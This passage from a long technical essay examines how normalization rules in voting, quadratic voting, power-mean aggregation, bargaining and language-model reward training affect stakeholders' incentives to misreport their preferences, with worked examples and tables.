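| 1,000 times | 14% | 18% |
| No other race possible | 8% | 11% |

So variance normalization rewards honesty better than range normalization over a wide span of beliefs, and does worse only when stakeholders are nearly sure who the contenders are. The relevant part of the table depends on the group. A committee that scores ten proposals before any discussion may be near the top of the table. In a large electorate with regular polls, a close race between the two leaders can easily be more than a thousand times as likely as one between two minor candidates.

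Weighting the options can reduce the problem. The false gap between two contenders x and y is the square root of 1/w(x) + 1/w(y), so it is small if both have large weights. If the two middle options get a weight of 0.4 each and the other eight get 0.025 each, the false gap between the middle two falls to 2.24 and the honest one rises to 0.67, so the lie multiplies the stakeholder's influence by 3.4 instead of 12.8. But whoever sets the weights has to guess the contenders correctly. The false gap between two options with weights of 0.025 is 8.9, so a lie about them is more effective than before.

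### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes, and a person who casts n votes on one option pays n². Casting 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third costs 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a version in which everyone gets the same number of credits to spend on a single choice among several options.

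The credit budget in quadratic voting is nearly the same constraint as variance normalization. The squares of a stakeholder's z-scores over m equally weighted options add up to m, as if the stakeholder had spent m credits. Unlike z-scores, quadratic votes don't have to add up to zero, but the best ones do, because the c(x) do. Theory and evidence about quadratic voting are therefore directly relevant to variance normalization.

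Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, explain the case for quadratic voting when a group chooses between two options. One more vote is worth the voter's stake in the outcome times the chance that the vote matters. Buying v votes costs v², so one more vote costs about 2v, which is proportional to the votes already bought. A voter who buys until one more vote costs as much as it is worth therefore buys votes in proportion to the stake, as long as everybody sees the same chance of mattering. Only a quadratic price has this property. Lalley and Weyl then show that the assumption of equal chances is false in equilibrium. It holds approximately for most voters, but when opinion leans one way, a rare voter with an extreme stake on the losing side may buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The probability that such a voter exists shrinks in inverse proportion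 to the size of the group, and they prove that the expected loss of welfare goes to zero as the group grows.

That argument concerns one pair of options, so voters don't have to choose which race to put their votes into. Voters in their model also pay with money, which provides the common scale that normalization is meant to construct. With several options and a fixed budget, voters put their votes where they are most likely to affect the result. Georgescu and colleagues prove that with several options, with or without a fixed budget, a voter can have reason to rate another option above their sincere favourite to get a better result. In the 10-option example, someone who expects a race between their fifth and sixth choices gives 2.24 votes to the fifth and none to the first. Range voting never creates this incentive, because c(x) for a favourite is never negative and giving it the top score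 doesn't limit the scores the voter can give other options.

Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion quadratic voting's most serious weakness. Spreading votes over several people makes each vote cheaper, and they cite Weyl's earlier result that a coalition pays least when every member casts the group's average votes. Variance normalization has the same weakness. Suppose two stakeholders' z-scores are uncorrelated. If both report the average of the two, normalization multiplies it by √2, so their combined scores are 1.41 times as large as when each reports honestly.

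Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, object to a different part of the theory. The main papers mostly assume that everybody votes and calculates perfectly, but people turn out for other reasons, which plausibly also affect how they vote.

### Quadratic ballots in surveys

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) tested whether ordinary people can use such a budget. In February 2016 they asked registered American voters about ten policy proposals, such as a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion, and randomly assigned each person to one of three surveys. In the first, 1,095 people answered on a seven-point Likert scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". In the second, 1,048 people divided 100 credits among the proposals at quadratic prices. In the third, 1,055 people did both, starting with the Likert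 scale.

Completion rates were similar, between 65 and 68 per cent. People using credits spent about 30 seconds longer on the questions than people using the Likert scale (132 seconds against 102) and revised their answers five times on average instead of once. In the group that used both, 13.1 per cent of people gave the most extreme Likert answer on at least eight of the ten proposals, but only 7.2 per cent cast three or more votes on that many. One would expect a fixed budget to have this moderating effect. Casting three or more votes on each of eight proposals was possible, but it used at least 72 credits and left few for stronger votes.

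The researchers also asked people to tick the issues they wanted more information about in order to take action. People who strongly favoured a proposal ticked it about equally often under both methods, 42.3 per cent with the Likert scale and 42.8 per cent with credits. Among those using credits, people who spent more votes were more likely to want to act, while the Likert scale put all strong supporters in one category.

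People rated the quadratic survey lower than the Likert one (7.9 versus 8.5 out of 10), and some complained that it didn't let them express how they really felt. Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on a proposal, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that, to use up leftover credits, some bought a single vote on issues they were neutral about. Variance normalization does something similar to everybody, since it scales up weak preferences until they use the full budget.

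A later paper, *I can show what I really like*, reports two randomized experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, one on public opinion and one on how people use technology. It argues that quadratic voting can elicit people's relative preferences under limited resources more accurately than a Likert scale, if they get enough credits.

These results are encouraging about honest use, since people can evidently spread a budget of squares in a way that reflects how much they care. They provide little evidence about lying, because the survey answers decided nothing and the ten proposals weren't rivals, so nobody had a reason to move credits towards an expected contest.

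### When everyone concentrates on the contenders

Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist who wrote the STAR voting study with Wolk and Ogren, has warned strongly against variance normalization. Quinn thinks that voters in practice are far from sharing beliefs about who will win, and that quadratic voting encourages particularly bad strategic voting compared with other normalization methods. Two invented elections with 100 voters show how that could happen.

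In the first, 35 people score A, B and M at 1, 0 and 0.9, and 35 score them at 0, 1 and 0.9. The other 30 like M best and slightly prefer A to B. With honest z-scores, M wins by a wide margin. But if everybody expects a race between A and B, everybody, including M's own supporters, reports 1.22 for whichever of the two they prefer, −1.22 for the other and 0 for M. The totals are 36.7 for A, 0 for M and −36.7 for B, so A wins although 65 of the 100 prefer M to A. The belief that A or B would win is self-fulfilling, and the same would be true of a belief about any other pair.

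But the belief is only half confirmed, because M finishes ahead of B. If the group publishes the totals and votes again, people may expect a race between A and M, which M wins. This correction depends on negative scores. Under a quadratic rule that only allowed votes in favour, A's side would put everything on A and B's side everything on B. M would then score zero and finish last, and the false belief would look correct, as it can under plurality voting.

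Negative scores can also elect an unpopular candidate. In the second election, 45 people have true scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and D, and another 45 have true scores of 0.9, 1 and 0. The remaining 10 want only D and report honestly. The 90 all assume D can't win, so each reports scores that normalize to 1.22 for their favourite, −1.22 for its rival and 0 for D. The two camps' scores for A and B cancel out. Each of the 10 gives D a z-score of 1.41 and the other two −0.71. A and B therefore total −7.1 each and D totals 14.1, so D wins although 90 per cent of the group put it last. D would still win unless one camp outnumbered the other by 18 or more.

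If the 90 bury their rival under range normalization, A and B get 45 points each and D gets 10. Burying B under that rule lowers it only to the level of D, while variance normalization rewards pushing B below D. Since their belief about D was wrong, the 90 voters would presumably not repeat the mistake after seeing the result. But a group that decides only once, such as a city choosing a site for a clinic, couldn't correct it.

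## How the power-mean parameter changes what a false report gains

A stakeholder gains by exaggerating their scores when the group adds everyone's scores, and by compressing them when only the lowest score counts. The shift from exaggerating to compressing as p falls is easiest to follow before any normalization.

### Raw rewards

For p between 0 and 1, the option with the highest power mean is the one with the largest sum of u_i^p. For p below 0, it is the one with the smallest sum, because the final power 1/p is negative and reverses the order. If a stakeholder multiplies all their rewards by k, their term in every option's sum becomes k^p times as large. The group then chooses as if it had counted that person k^p times.

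| p | Weight after reporting rewards 10 times too large | Weight after reporting rewards 10 times too small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| −5 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |

At p = 0, a false unit changes nothing.

Multiplying a stakeholder's reported rewards by k has two effects. It makes every gap between their options k times as large, which adds influence when k is above 1. It also makes them look k times better off, which changes their priority by a factor of k^(p − 1), because the power mean weights one more unit for someone at level u in proportion to u^(p − 1). Together, the two effects multiply the stakeholder's influence by k^p. The stakeholder therefore gains by exaggerating when p is positive and by compressing when p is negative, because the change in priority then outweighs the change in the gaps.

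Nothing limits the scaling factor k, so with raw reports, each stakeholder can gain by distorting their scale more than the others do, at every p except 0. Near 0, the distortion has to be huge. To gain a weight of 10 at p = 0.1, a stakeholder would have to multiply their rewards by ten billion, which others would presumably notice. At p = −1, dividing them by 10 is enough. Under the minimum, a stakeholder whose reports are lower than everyone else's on every option decides the outcome alone.

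The bounds that Kim and colleagues place on rewards would limit how much stakeholders can change their weight by rescaling their rewards. If every reward lies between two positive numbers L and U, nobody can rescale by more than a factor of U/L, which changes their weight by at most a factor of (U/L)^|p|. Even if U is only ten times L, that factor is 100,000 at p = −5.

Below p = 1, stakeholders can also gain by moving the zero point. Subtracting a constant from all their reported rewards doesn't change the gaps between them, but it makes the stakeholder look worse off, which raises their priority.

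### Lies about shape

Range normalization cancels both k and the constant, so the only lies that still have an effect are those about options between a stakeholder's best and worst. The next table shows the case of an option that a stakeholder truly scores at 0.5.

| p | What the honest 0.5 adds to the option's sum | What burying it at 0 removes | What raising it to 1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
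| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

As p falls towards 0, burying becomes more powerful and raising becomes nearly useless. An honest report at p = 0.1 gives a middling option almost full marks, so it is close to a ballot that rejects only the voter's last choice. Armstrong and Mattei find a related result for ballots that contain only rankings. In a large electorate, if the aim is the highest minimum, the best rule that gives points by rank is the veto rule, which gives a point to every option except the voter's last.

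For p between 0 and 1, a strategic stakeholder can undo the power. Someone who wants an option to count for 0.5 at p = 0.1 can report 0.5^10, which is about 0.001. Because stakeholders can produce any count from 0 to 1 this way, they face the same choices as in range voting, and in a large group their best reports are again zeros and ones. If all of them are strategic, the group ends up with approval voting whichever p in this range it chooses.

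The value of p still matters to honest stakeholders, because it changes how much influence they give up by reporting honestly. If only A and B can win, Ana's honest scores of 1 and 0.7 give her 1 − 0.7^p of the influence she could have, which is 30 per cent at p = 1, 16 per cent at p = 0.5 and 3.5 per cent at p = 0.1. For someone who honestly scores the two contenders at 0.1 and 0, the share instead rises from 10 per cent at p = 1 to 79 per cent at p = 0.1. Lowering p moves influence towards people choosing between options they dislike, as intended, but anyone can falsely report disliking the options.

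### Vetoes

At p = 0 and below, a score of 0 is a veto, because it brings the option's power mean to 0. Raising a score has no comparable effect. At p = −1, for instance, where a lower sum of u^p is better, raising an option's score from 0.5 to 1 lowers the sum by 1, while lowering the score toward 0 raises the sum without limit.

Under the product or the minimum, if two stakeholders with different favourites each report 0 for everything but their favourite, every option scores 0. For Ana and Ben, all three options then tie, so a random tie-break chooses C, the last choice of both, one time in three. Neither can safely stop, because if only one of them reports this way, that person gets their favourite. Under relative utilitarianism, only A and B tied when Ana and Ben each reported 0 for the other's favourite.

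Comparing tied options more finely helps. *On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont, 2013) studies a rule that applies range normalization and then the leximin ordering, which compares the worst-off stakeholders first, then the second worst-off, and so on. When all reports consist of zeros and ones, leximin picks the option with the fewest zeros, as approval voting does, so C loses.

Leximin also makes retaliation effective. Suppose Ana alone vetoes B in a group with five people like Ben. A wins, because its lowest score is 0.6 and B's is 0. If one of the five then scores A at 0, the lowest scores tie and leximin compares the second-lowest, which are 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so B wins again. Under the plain minimum, A, B and C would remain tied however many of the five retaliated.

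### Ana against five people like Ben

Ana can usually get her way with something less drastic than a veto. Let b be the score she reports for B, and let the five others honestly score A at 0.6 and B at 1. For p between 0 and 1, A beats B when

1 + 5 × 0.6^p > b^p + 5

which rearranges to

b < (5 × 0.6^p − 4)^(1/p)

For negative p, the winning option has the smaller sum, which reverses the first inequality. Taking the power 1/p reverses it back, so the same formula holds. The expression in brackets is positive only if 0.6^p is above 0.8, so p must be below log 0.8 / log 0.6, or about 0.44. Above that, Ana can't make A win even by scoring B at 0. The upper limit on b approaches 0.6^5 as p approaches 0, and 0.6 as p falls towards minus infinity.

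With n people like Ben, the 5 becomes n and the 4 becomes n − 1. The table gives the score Ana must stay below for A to win. Her true score is 0.7, so an honest report never makes A win.

| p | 1 person like Ben | 5 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.026 | impossible |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.078 | 6.5 × 10^−23 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.015 |
| −5 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
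| −∞ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Against one person like Ben, p makes no difference. In larger groups, it changes both whether Ana can win and how far she has to lie. At p = 0.25, she can outvote up to eight people, but only by reporting a score near 0. At p = 0 and below, she can outvote any number.

Under the minimum, Ana's power does not shrink as the group grows, because only the lowest score for each option counts. A thousand people who score B at 1 do no more for it than one does. Ana needs to lower her score from 0.7 to 0.59, which nobody could distinguish from an honest opinion, while a lie would be easier to suspect if she had to report 0.026.

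The others can do the same to her. Under the minimum rule, A beats B if A's lowest score is above B's. If Ana reports 0.59 for B, one person like Ben can report 0.58 for A, and she can then report 0.57 for B. If they keep undercutting each other, both scores fall to 0 and all three options tie.

### Lotteries and shared budgets

Vetoes are this strong because the group has to pick exactly one option. Suppose it can choose a lottery instead, or divide a budget, and that it applies the power mean to each person's expected score. Let a be the chance of A, with B as the alternative. If Ana scores B at 0, her reported expected score is a, and each of the n others has 1 − 0.4a. Setting the derivative to zero gives

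a = 1 / (0.4 + (0.4n)^(1/(1 − p)))

for p below 1, provided the result is at most 1.

| p | Chance of A after Ana's veto, 5 others | Chance of A, 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.06% |
| 0 | 42% | 2.5% |
| −1 | 55% | 15% |
| −∞ | 71% | 71% |

If Ana reports honestly, B is certain to win at every p in the table except the minimum, where A has a 43 per cent chance. So at p = 0, her veto against five others gives A a 42 per cent chance of winning instead of certainty, and that chance shrinks as the group grows. At the minimum, the group's size still makes no difference.

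Lotteries weaken the veto only if the scoring method averages over possible results before taking the power mean. Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways to score a policy with uncertain results. The first averages each stakeholder's reward over the possible results and then takes the power mean. The second takes the power mean of each result and then averages. Under the second method, a lottery scores no higher than its best outcome, so the group can do just as well by choosing a single option, and Ana's veto is as strong as it was without lotteries. They consider the first method more suitable for a policy that runs many times and the second better when a single run matters most.

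Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, prove limits on how much a voter can gain from such lies when a budget is divided among projects. In their main model, each voter approves or disapproves of each project, and a voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to approved projects. They measure a rule by the largest factor by which lying can multiply a voter's utility. This factor is 1 for maximizing the sum of utilities, so nobody can gain by lying, and 2 for maximizing the product. For the leximin rule, it grows in proportion to the number of projects.

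They also prove that maximizing any sum of strictly concave functions of the utilities, which covers every power mean with a finite p below 1, gives a factor of at least 2, so all of these rules do worse than p = 1. But the perfect score at p = 1 depends on voters' true preferences being all-or-nothing. When there are middling options, adding scores is open to burying too, as Ana's case shows.

In one example, seven voters choose among three projects. Two voters approve only a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. The leximin rule splits the budget equally between a and c, so the voter who approves b and c gets a utility of one half. If that voter hides their approval of c, they seem to get nothing from this split, so the rule instead gives each project a third. The voter's true utility rises to two thirds. This is compression, since the voter gains by hiding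 a source of satisfaction.

Aziz and colleagues also ran simulations, in which some voter could gain by lying in almost every case under both the product and leximin. The gains were much larger under leximin than under the product, where they were never large.

### Floors

A group that must choose a single option can limit vetoes by raising the lowest possible score. With a floor f, a normalized score u becomes f + (1 − f) × u, so no score can fall below f. The table gives the number of people like Ben that Ana can outvote by scoring B as low as the scale allows.

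| p | No floor | Floor of 0.01 | Floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | any number | 9 | 5 |
| −1 | any number | 150 | 15 |
| −5 | any number | about 870 million | about 12,000 |
| −∞ | any number | any number | any number |

At p = 0, even a small floor f gives a lot of protection, because a veto can lower the logarithm of an option's product by at most log(1/f). Making the floor ten times smaller lets Ana outvote only four or five more people. At p = −1, the same change lets her outvote ten times as many. At p = −5, neither floor protects a group of ordinary size. Under the minimum rule, no floor helps, because Ana doesn't need an extreme score to outvote the others.

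A floor limits what people gain by falsely claiming misery, but it also discounts true claims, so it can change the decision even when everyone is honest. Suppose two people score option X at 0.02 and 1, and option Y at 0.2 and 0.3. Without a floor, the product is 0.02 for X and 0.06 for Y, so the group picks Y. With a floor of 0.1, the product is 0.118 for X and 0.104 for Y, so the group picks X, which leaves one person with almost nothing.

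*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large constant of this kind to decide whose preferences to collect when an AI model supplies the remaining labels for training. Each person's utility, between 0 and 1, measures how accurately the labels represent them. The paper adds 0.5 to each utility and, in one setting, uses p = −5, so one more unit for someone at level U counts in proportion to (U + 0.5)^−6. A person at 0 counts 729 times as much as a person at 1, instead of infinitely more. In practice the spread is much narrower. If the AI model gives every answer a 50 per cent chance, the person already has a utility of 0.75 and counts about three times as much as someone whose labels are perfect. The utilities are estimated, not reported, but the constant would limit the gain from false reports in the same way.

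### Adding a constant to z-scores

Z-scores need an added constant at almost every p other than 1. The minimum is an exception because adding the same number to everyone's scores doesn't change which option has the highest minimum. The constant has to be large enough to offset the lowest z-score anyone could report. Among m equally weighted options, that is −√(m − 1), which occurs when one option is at the bottom and all the others tie. The others then have z-scores of 1/√(m − 1), which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The lowest z-score is −1.41 with 3 options, −3 with 10 and −10 with 101.

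Adding a constant d weakens the priority for people who are doing badly. When d is large compared with the z-scores, expanding the power mean around d gives approximately

d + (average z-score) − ((1 − p) / (2d)) × (variance of the z-scores across stakeholders)

The last term is the penalty for inequality, and it shrinks as d grows. If an option gives one person a z-score of 1 and another −1, its power mean at p = −1 and d = 3 is 2.67, the same as if both had −0.33. At d = 10 it is 9.9, the same as if both had −0.1. So if a group lengthens its list from 10 options to 101 and raises d from 3 to 10 to keep every score at or above 0, the penalty falls to less than a third of its size, even though p is unchanged.

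The group could lower p to compensate. At d = 10, it would need p of about −5.7 to match the penalty that p = −1 gives at d = 3. If it keeps raising d and lowering p so that (1 − p)/d stays at some number c, the rule approaches one that picks the option with the smallest sum of e^(−c × z). That rule does not need d, so it may be the more natural way to combine z-scores with a concern for the worst-off.

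The gain from a false report also depends on d. At p = 1, Ana's best false z-scores can outvote two people like Ben. At p = 0 with d = 2, she can outvote four by reporting 0.91, −1.39 and 0.48 for A, B and C. With d = 10, she can again outvote only two.

Variance normalization limits how many options one person can score very low. If a stakeholder gives j of m options the same low score and ties the rest, each of the j options gets a normalized score of −√((m − j)/j). With 10 options, that is −3 for a single option, −2 each for two, and only −0.33 each for all nine rivals of a favourite. Range normalization lets the same person give all nine rivals 0, the lowest possible score.

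When the rule takes the minimum, this limit does not stop Ana. With three options, if she reports 1, b and 0, her z-score for B equals Ben's z-score for A, which he rates 0.6, exactly when b is 0.6. Her threshold is therefore the same as before, and it still does not depend on the size of the group.

### Bargaining

Economists have studied false reports at low p mainly in bargaining, where people either agree unanimously or fall back on a disagreement outcome. Nash's bargaining rule maximizes the product of everyone's gains over that outcome. The rule of Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, maximizes the smallest normalized gain. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the formula. Each person's gain is

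(u − disagreement) / (best − disagreement)

where "best" is the most that the person could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. This is range normalization followed by the minimum, with disagreement in place of the worst option.

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes both bargaining rules as collective normalizations. Each rule amounts to adding weighted scores, where each person's weight depends on everyone's reports.

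When Ana and Ben divided 100 units of money, Ben, whose score is the square root of his share, got 33 units under the product and 38 under the minimum. The two bargaining rules give these same shares if both people get nothing without an agreement. Kıbrıs gets the same proportions for a country negotiating its import tariff with the European Union. If Ben pretends to be risk-neutral like Ana, the product and the minimum both give him 50 units. His true score rises to 0.71, from 0.58 under the product or 0.62 under the minimum.

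Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this holds generally for two people under both rules. As Kıbrıs reports the theorem, a person does better against an opponent who ranks outcomes the same way but has a more concave utility function, meaning one that is more risk-averse. Someone who reports a less concave function therefore gains. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, this is because a more concave curve between 0 and 1 lies above a less concave one. If Ben reports the more concave curve, he looks better satisfied with any given share, so he reaches the same normalized gain as Ana with less money. He therefore gains by understating his satisfaction with middling shares, which is the same kind of lie as Ana's about B.

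Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, had already shown that if both people may report any concave function under Nash's rule, each does best to report the least concave one, whatever the other does. For a single good, that is a straight line, and the two divide the good equally. Lying therefore has a limit and does no great harm here, though Ana loses 17 units. She cannot gain by lying herself because her honest report is already a straight line.

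The limit comes from requiring reports to be concave. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) shows this by dropping the requirement. In its version of the game, a coin toss awards everything to one person if the reports are too greedy to allow a normal settlement. No single report is best in this game, and any efficient division can be an equilibrium if each person truly likes it at least as much as the coin toss. For Ana and Ben, that means any division that gives Ben between 25 and 50 units. Whoever can commit to a report first chooses among these divisions.

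The concavity requirement stops Ben from scoring half the money below 0.5. A list of options has no similar limit, because the group can't tell from A, B and C how low Ana's honest score for B could be. The bargaining results are therefore more reassuring about dividing money than about choosing from a list.

A player could sometimes gain by overstating caution instead of pretending to be indifferent to risk. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that are themselves gambles and might leave someone worse off than disagreement would. A more cautious player then has to be offered better terms to accept the risk.

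Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, find the usual relationship between risk aversion and bargaining outcomes fragile even without such gambles. For any bargainer, they construct another who is more averse to every risk except those that include a breakdown of the talks or something nearly as bad, and who still gets a better deal against every opponent. Attitudes to the worst outcomes matter most. Ben therefore gains by understating how much better a small share is than nothing, and he can report the value of larger shares truthfully.

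With several goods, people can also misstate which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, lets two people report any concave utility functions and studies a class of rules that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Sobel considers a market in which both people have the same budget and buy goods at market-clearing prices, but neither can buy more of any good than exists. Sobel proves that any allocation this market would produce under their true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome when they can lie.

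*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the result to larger groups that trade goods they already own, and adds a converse. If everyone reports a linear function in equilibrium, and everyone truly prefers having some of every good to lacking one, the outcome must be a market allocation. Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could therefore allow only linear reports. For public goods, which everyone shares, the result needs a similar condition on preferences even with two people. Without it, an equilibrium can leave both worse off than they need to be.

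The power-mean parameter p also affects how easily a stakeholder can find a profitable lie. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) compares the product with leximin for dividing goods among people who spread 1,000 points over the items, as on websites such as Spliddit. Both rules set each person's value for receiving everything at 1. Under leximin, the profitable small lie always raises the points on items the person won't get and lowers them on items they will. Under the product, small changes to the points on items a person doesn't get have no effect. Lying about the items they do get can still help, but whether to raise or lower those points depends on everyone's points, so a profitable lie takes more information to find.

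Suppose Ana gives a field 600 points and a vineyard 400, and Ben does the reverse. Leximin and the product rule both give Ana the field and Ben the vineyard, so each person scores 0.6. If Ana instead reports 500 points for each property, leximin scores her at only 0.5 for the field and gives her 9 per cent of the vineyard to make up for it. The product rule doesn't change the division. To get the same 9 per cent under the product rule, she has to claim that she prefers the vineyard, by 550 points to 450.

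## Normalization in language-model training

Developers of language models usually show a rater two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to many such choices, instead of asking for numerical rewards. The scale of the fitted rewards then depends on how consistently the rater chooses.

### How choices become rewards

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of choosing answer x over answer y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

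P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

A reward model is usually a language model trained to output one number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it to make raters' recorded choices between answers as likely as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss for each choice as log(1 + e^−g), where g is the preferred answer's reward minus the other's. If a rater chooses answer x over answer y with probability P, the implied difference between x's reward and y's is log(P/(1 − P)).

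| How often the rater chooses x | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

A rater who would honestly choose x 75 per cent of the time but pretends to be nearly certain raises the reward gap between x and y from 1.1 to 4.6. If the system adds up rewards without normalizing them, that rater's influence on the choice between x and y grows about fourfold. If the rater always chooses x, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap's final size depends on when training stops or what else limits it.

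A rater's consistency is only a rough guide to how much they care. A rater may reliably prefer the answer without a spelling mistake but hardly mind the mistake. The same rater may waver between two pieces of medical advice because the question is hard, even though the outcome matters a great deal.

Normalization cancels feigned certainty only if the feigning multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, which it usually doesn't. Suppose Ana sees each pair of A, B and C equally often and picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 99 per cent of the time. Because she prefers A to B as consistently as B to C, the fitted model puts B halfway between A and C. On the 0 to 1 scale, B gets 0.5 instead of her true 0.7, which is low enough for A to win if Ben's scores are honest. An honest rater who was just as certain would produce the same labels.

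The loss also doesn't determine the zero point. It depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A reward model will still output rewards at some level for each prompt, but the labels don't determine that level.

### What pairwise choices leave out

Many developers pool everybody's labels and fit a single reward function. Halpern and colleagues restate a theorem that, with unlimited labels and no restriction on the function, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda scores, which measure how often each answer beats another drawn at random. Pooling is therefore already a kind of normalization, since every label counts once no matter who gives it. Duplicates cause trouble here too, as the twelve colours of B did for variance normalization. Adding paraphrases of one answer can change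 the rewards of the others, and Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

Pooled choices are not enough to determine which answer has the higher total reward. Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer x by 4.6 and the other 70 prefer y by 1.1. On average x is ahead by 0.61, but it wins only 47 per cent of comparisons (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.25). A hundred raters who all preferred y by 0.11 would produce the same 47 per cent.

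Power means with p below 1 need still more information, because they depend on how the rewards are spread across people. In an example from the same survey, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The two answers have the same average utility, but the first has the higher product. If each rater compares them once, each answer wins half the time, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues conclude that one comparison per rater, with no information about intensity, is not enough to optimize an egalitarian objective that would separate these cases.

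The argument does not apply to richer data. The survey cites results that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater can identify the whole distribution of rater types, and that asking for the best of three answers can do much the same. Response times also carry some information about the intensity of preferences. Fitting a separate reward model to each rater or group recovers intensity too, if people choose more consistently when they care more, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. But this again raises the question of how to compare one model's units with another's.

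### Putting several reward models on one scale

The simplest way to normalize several reward models is to convert each one's scores to z-scores, using the mean and standard deviation of its scores on a reference model's answers. The reference model is normally the language model before this stage of training. A z-score above 0 then means that an answer scored higher than the reference model's answers do on average.

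Training with reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty's strength is β. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use it to define another normalization:

N(r(y)) = r(y) − β × log(E[e^(r/β)])

where E is the average over the reference model's answers to that prompt. The second term is the same for every answer, so the operator moves only the zero point. Wang and colleagues need it for max-min training, which maximizes the lowest reward (p = minus infinity). If one reward model's numbers were below another's for every answer, the minimum would mostly follow the lower model and ignore the other. After the operator, the average of e^(N/β) over the reference model's answers is exactly 1 for every reward model, so none can lie below another everywhere.

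The units are still arbitrary, but a stakeholder now gains by exaggerating her rewards, whereas under the plain minimum she gained by compressing them. Take two answers, A and B, that the reference model gives equally often, with β = 1. Ana's rewards are 1 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 1. The operator turns Ana's into 0.38 and −0.62, and the resulting policy chooses A half the time. If Ana multiplies her rewards by 10, the operator turns them into 0.69 and −9.31, and the policy chooses A 88 per cent of the time. Exaggeration works because the operator sets the zero point near her best answer, so a larger unit pushes her rewards for other answers further down.

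MPO trains one policy per reward, then multiplies the policies' answer probabilities together, each raised to a weight set by the max-min objective. Wang and colleagues tested it with Qwen 2.5-7B on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge the answers against the reference model's. With β = 0.5, the lowest win rate across the three goals was 53.1 per cent for MPO, 46.1 for max-min reinforcement learning on z-scored reward models, and 50.0 for an equal mixture of the three single-goal policies. With β = 0.1, the lowest win rates were 46.3, 44.6 and 44.8 per cent respectively. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregation operator, because MPO also replaces a whole stage of reinforcement learning.

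*Quark Medical Alignment*, the work on medical question answering at Alibaba that freezes its means and standard deviations, estimates them from the starting model's answers before reinforcement learning begins. It also cuts off scores beyond a threshold such as 5:

z(y) = clip((r(y) − μ) / σ, −5, 5)

Recomputed statistics would shift during training. As the model gets better at pleasing Ana, her scores for its answers vary less, and dividing by a newly computed standard deviation would magnify the remaining differences. The cut-off matters more with frozen statistics, because new answers can score far outside the range of the reference set.

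Forcing rewards to contribute equally caused problems even after they were put on equal scales. The Alibaba team first adjusted the weights so that each reward's weight times its average score made up the same share of the total. Each weight was therefore proportional to 1/(average score), which is also the priority that the product rule (p = 0) gives each stakeholder. This priority makes no sense for zero or negative scores, which z-scoring can produce, and the team had to reject any update when the total was negative. Training oscillated, and some skills collapsed. The team's explanation is that the rule did not account for how hard each goal was to learn, though the sign problem may have contributed. A replacement rule gave more weight to goals that were below target or looked unsafe, and less to goals that duplicated others. Physicians found 9 severe errors in the resulting model's answers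 to 100 hard questions, compared with 21 under equal contributions.

### GRPO, GDPO and CorrGRPO

Most recent work on normalization concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO gives each an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them first and normalize the total R within the group:

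advantage = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

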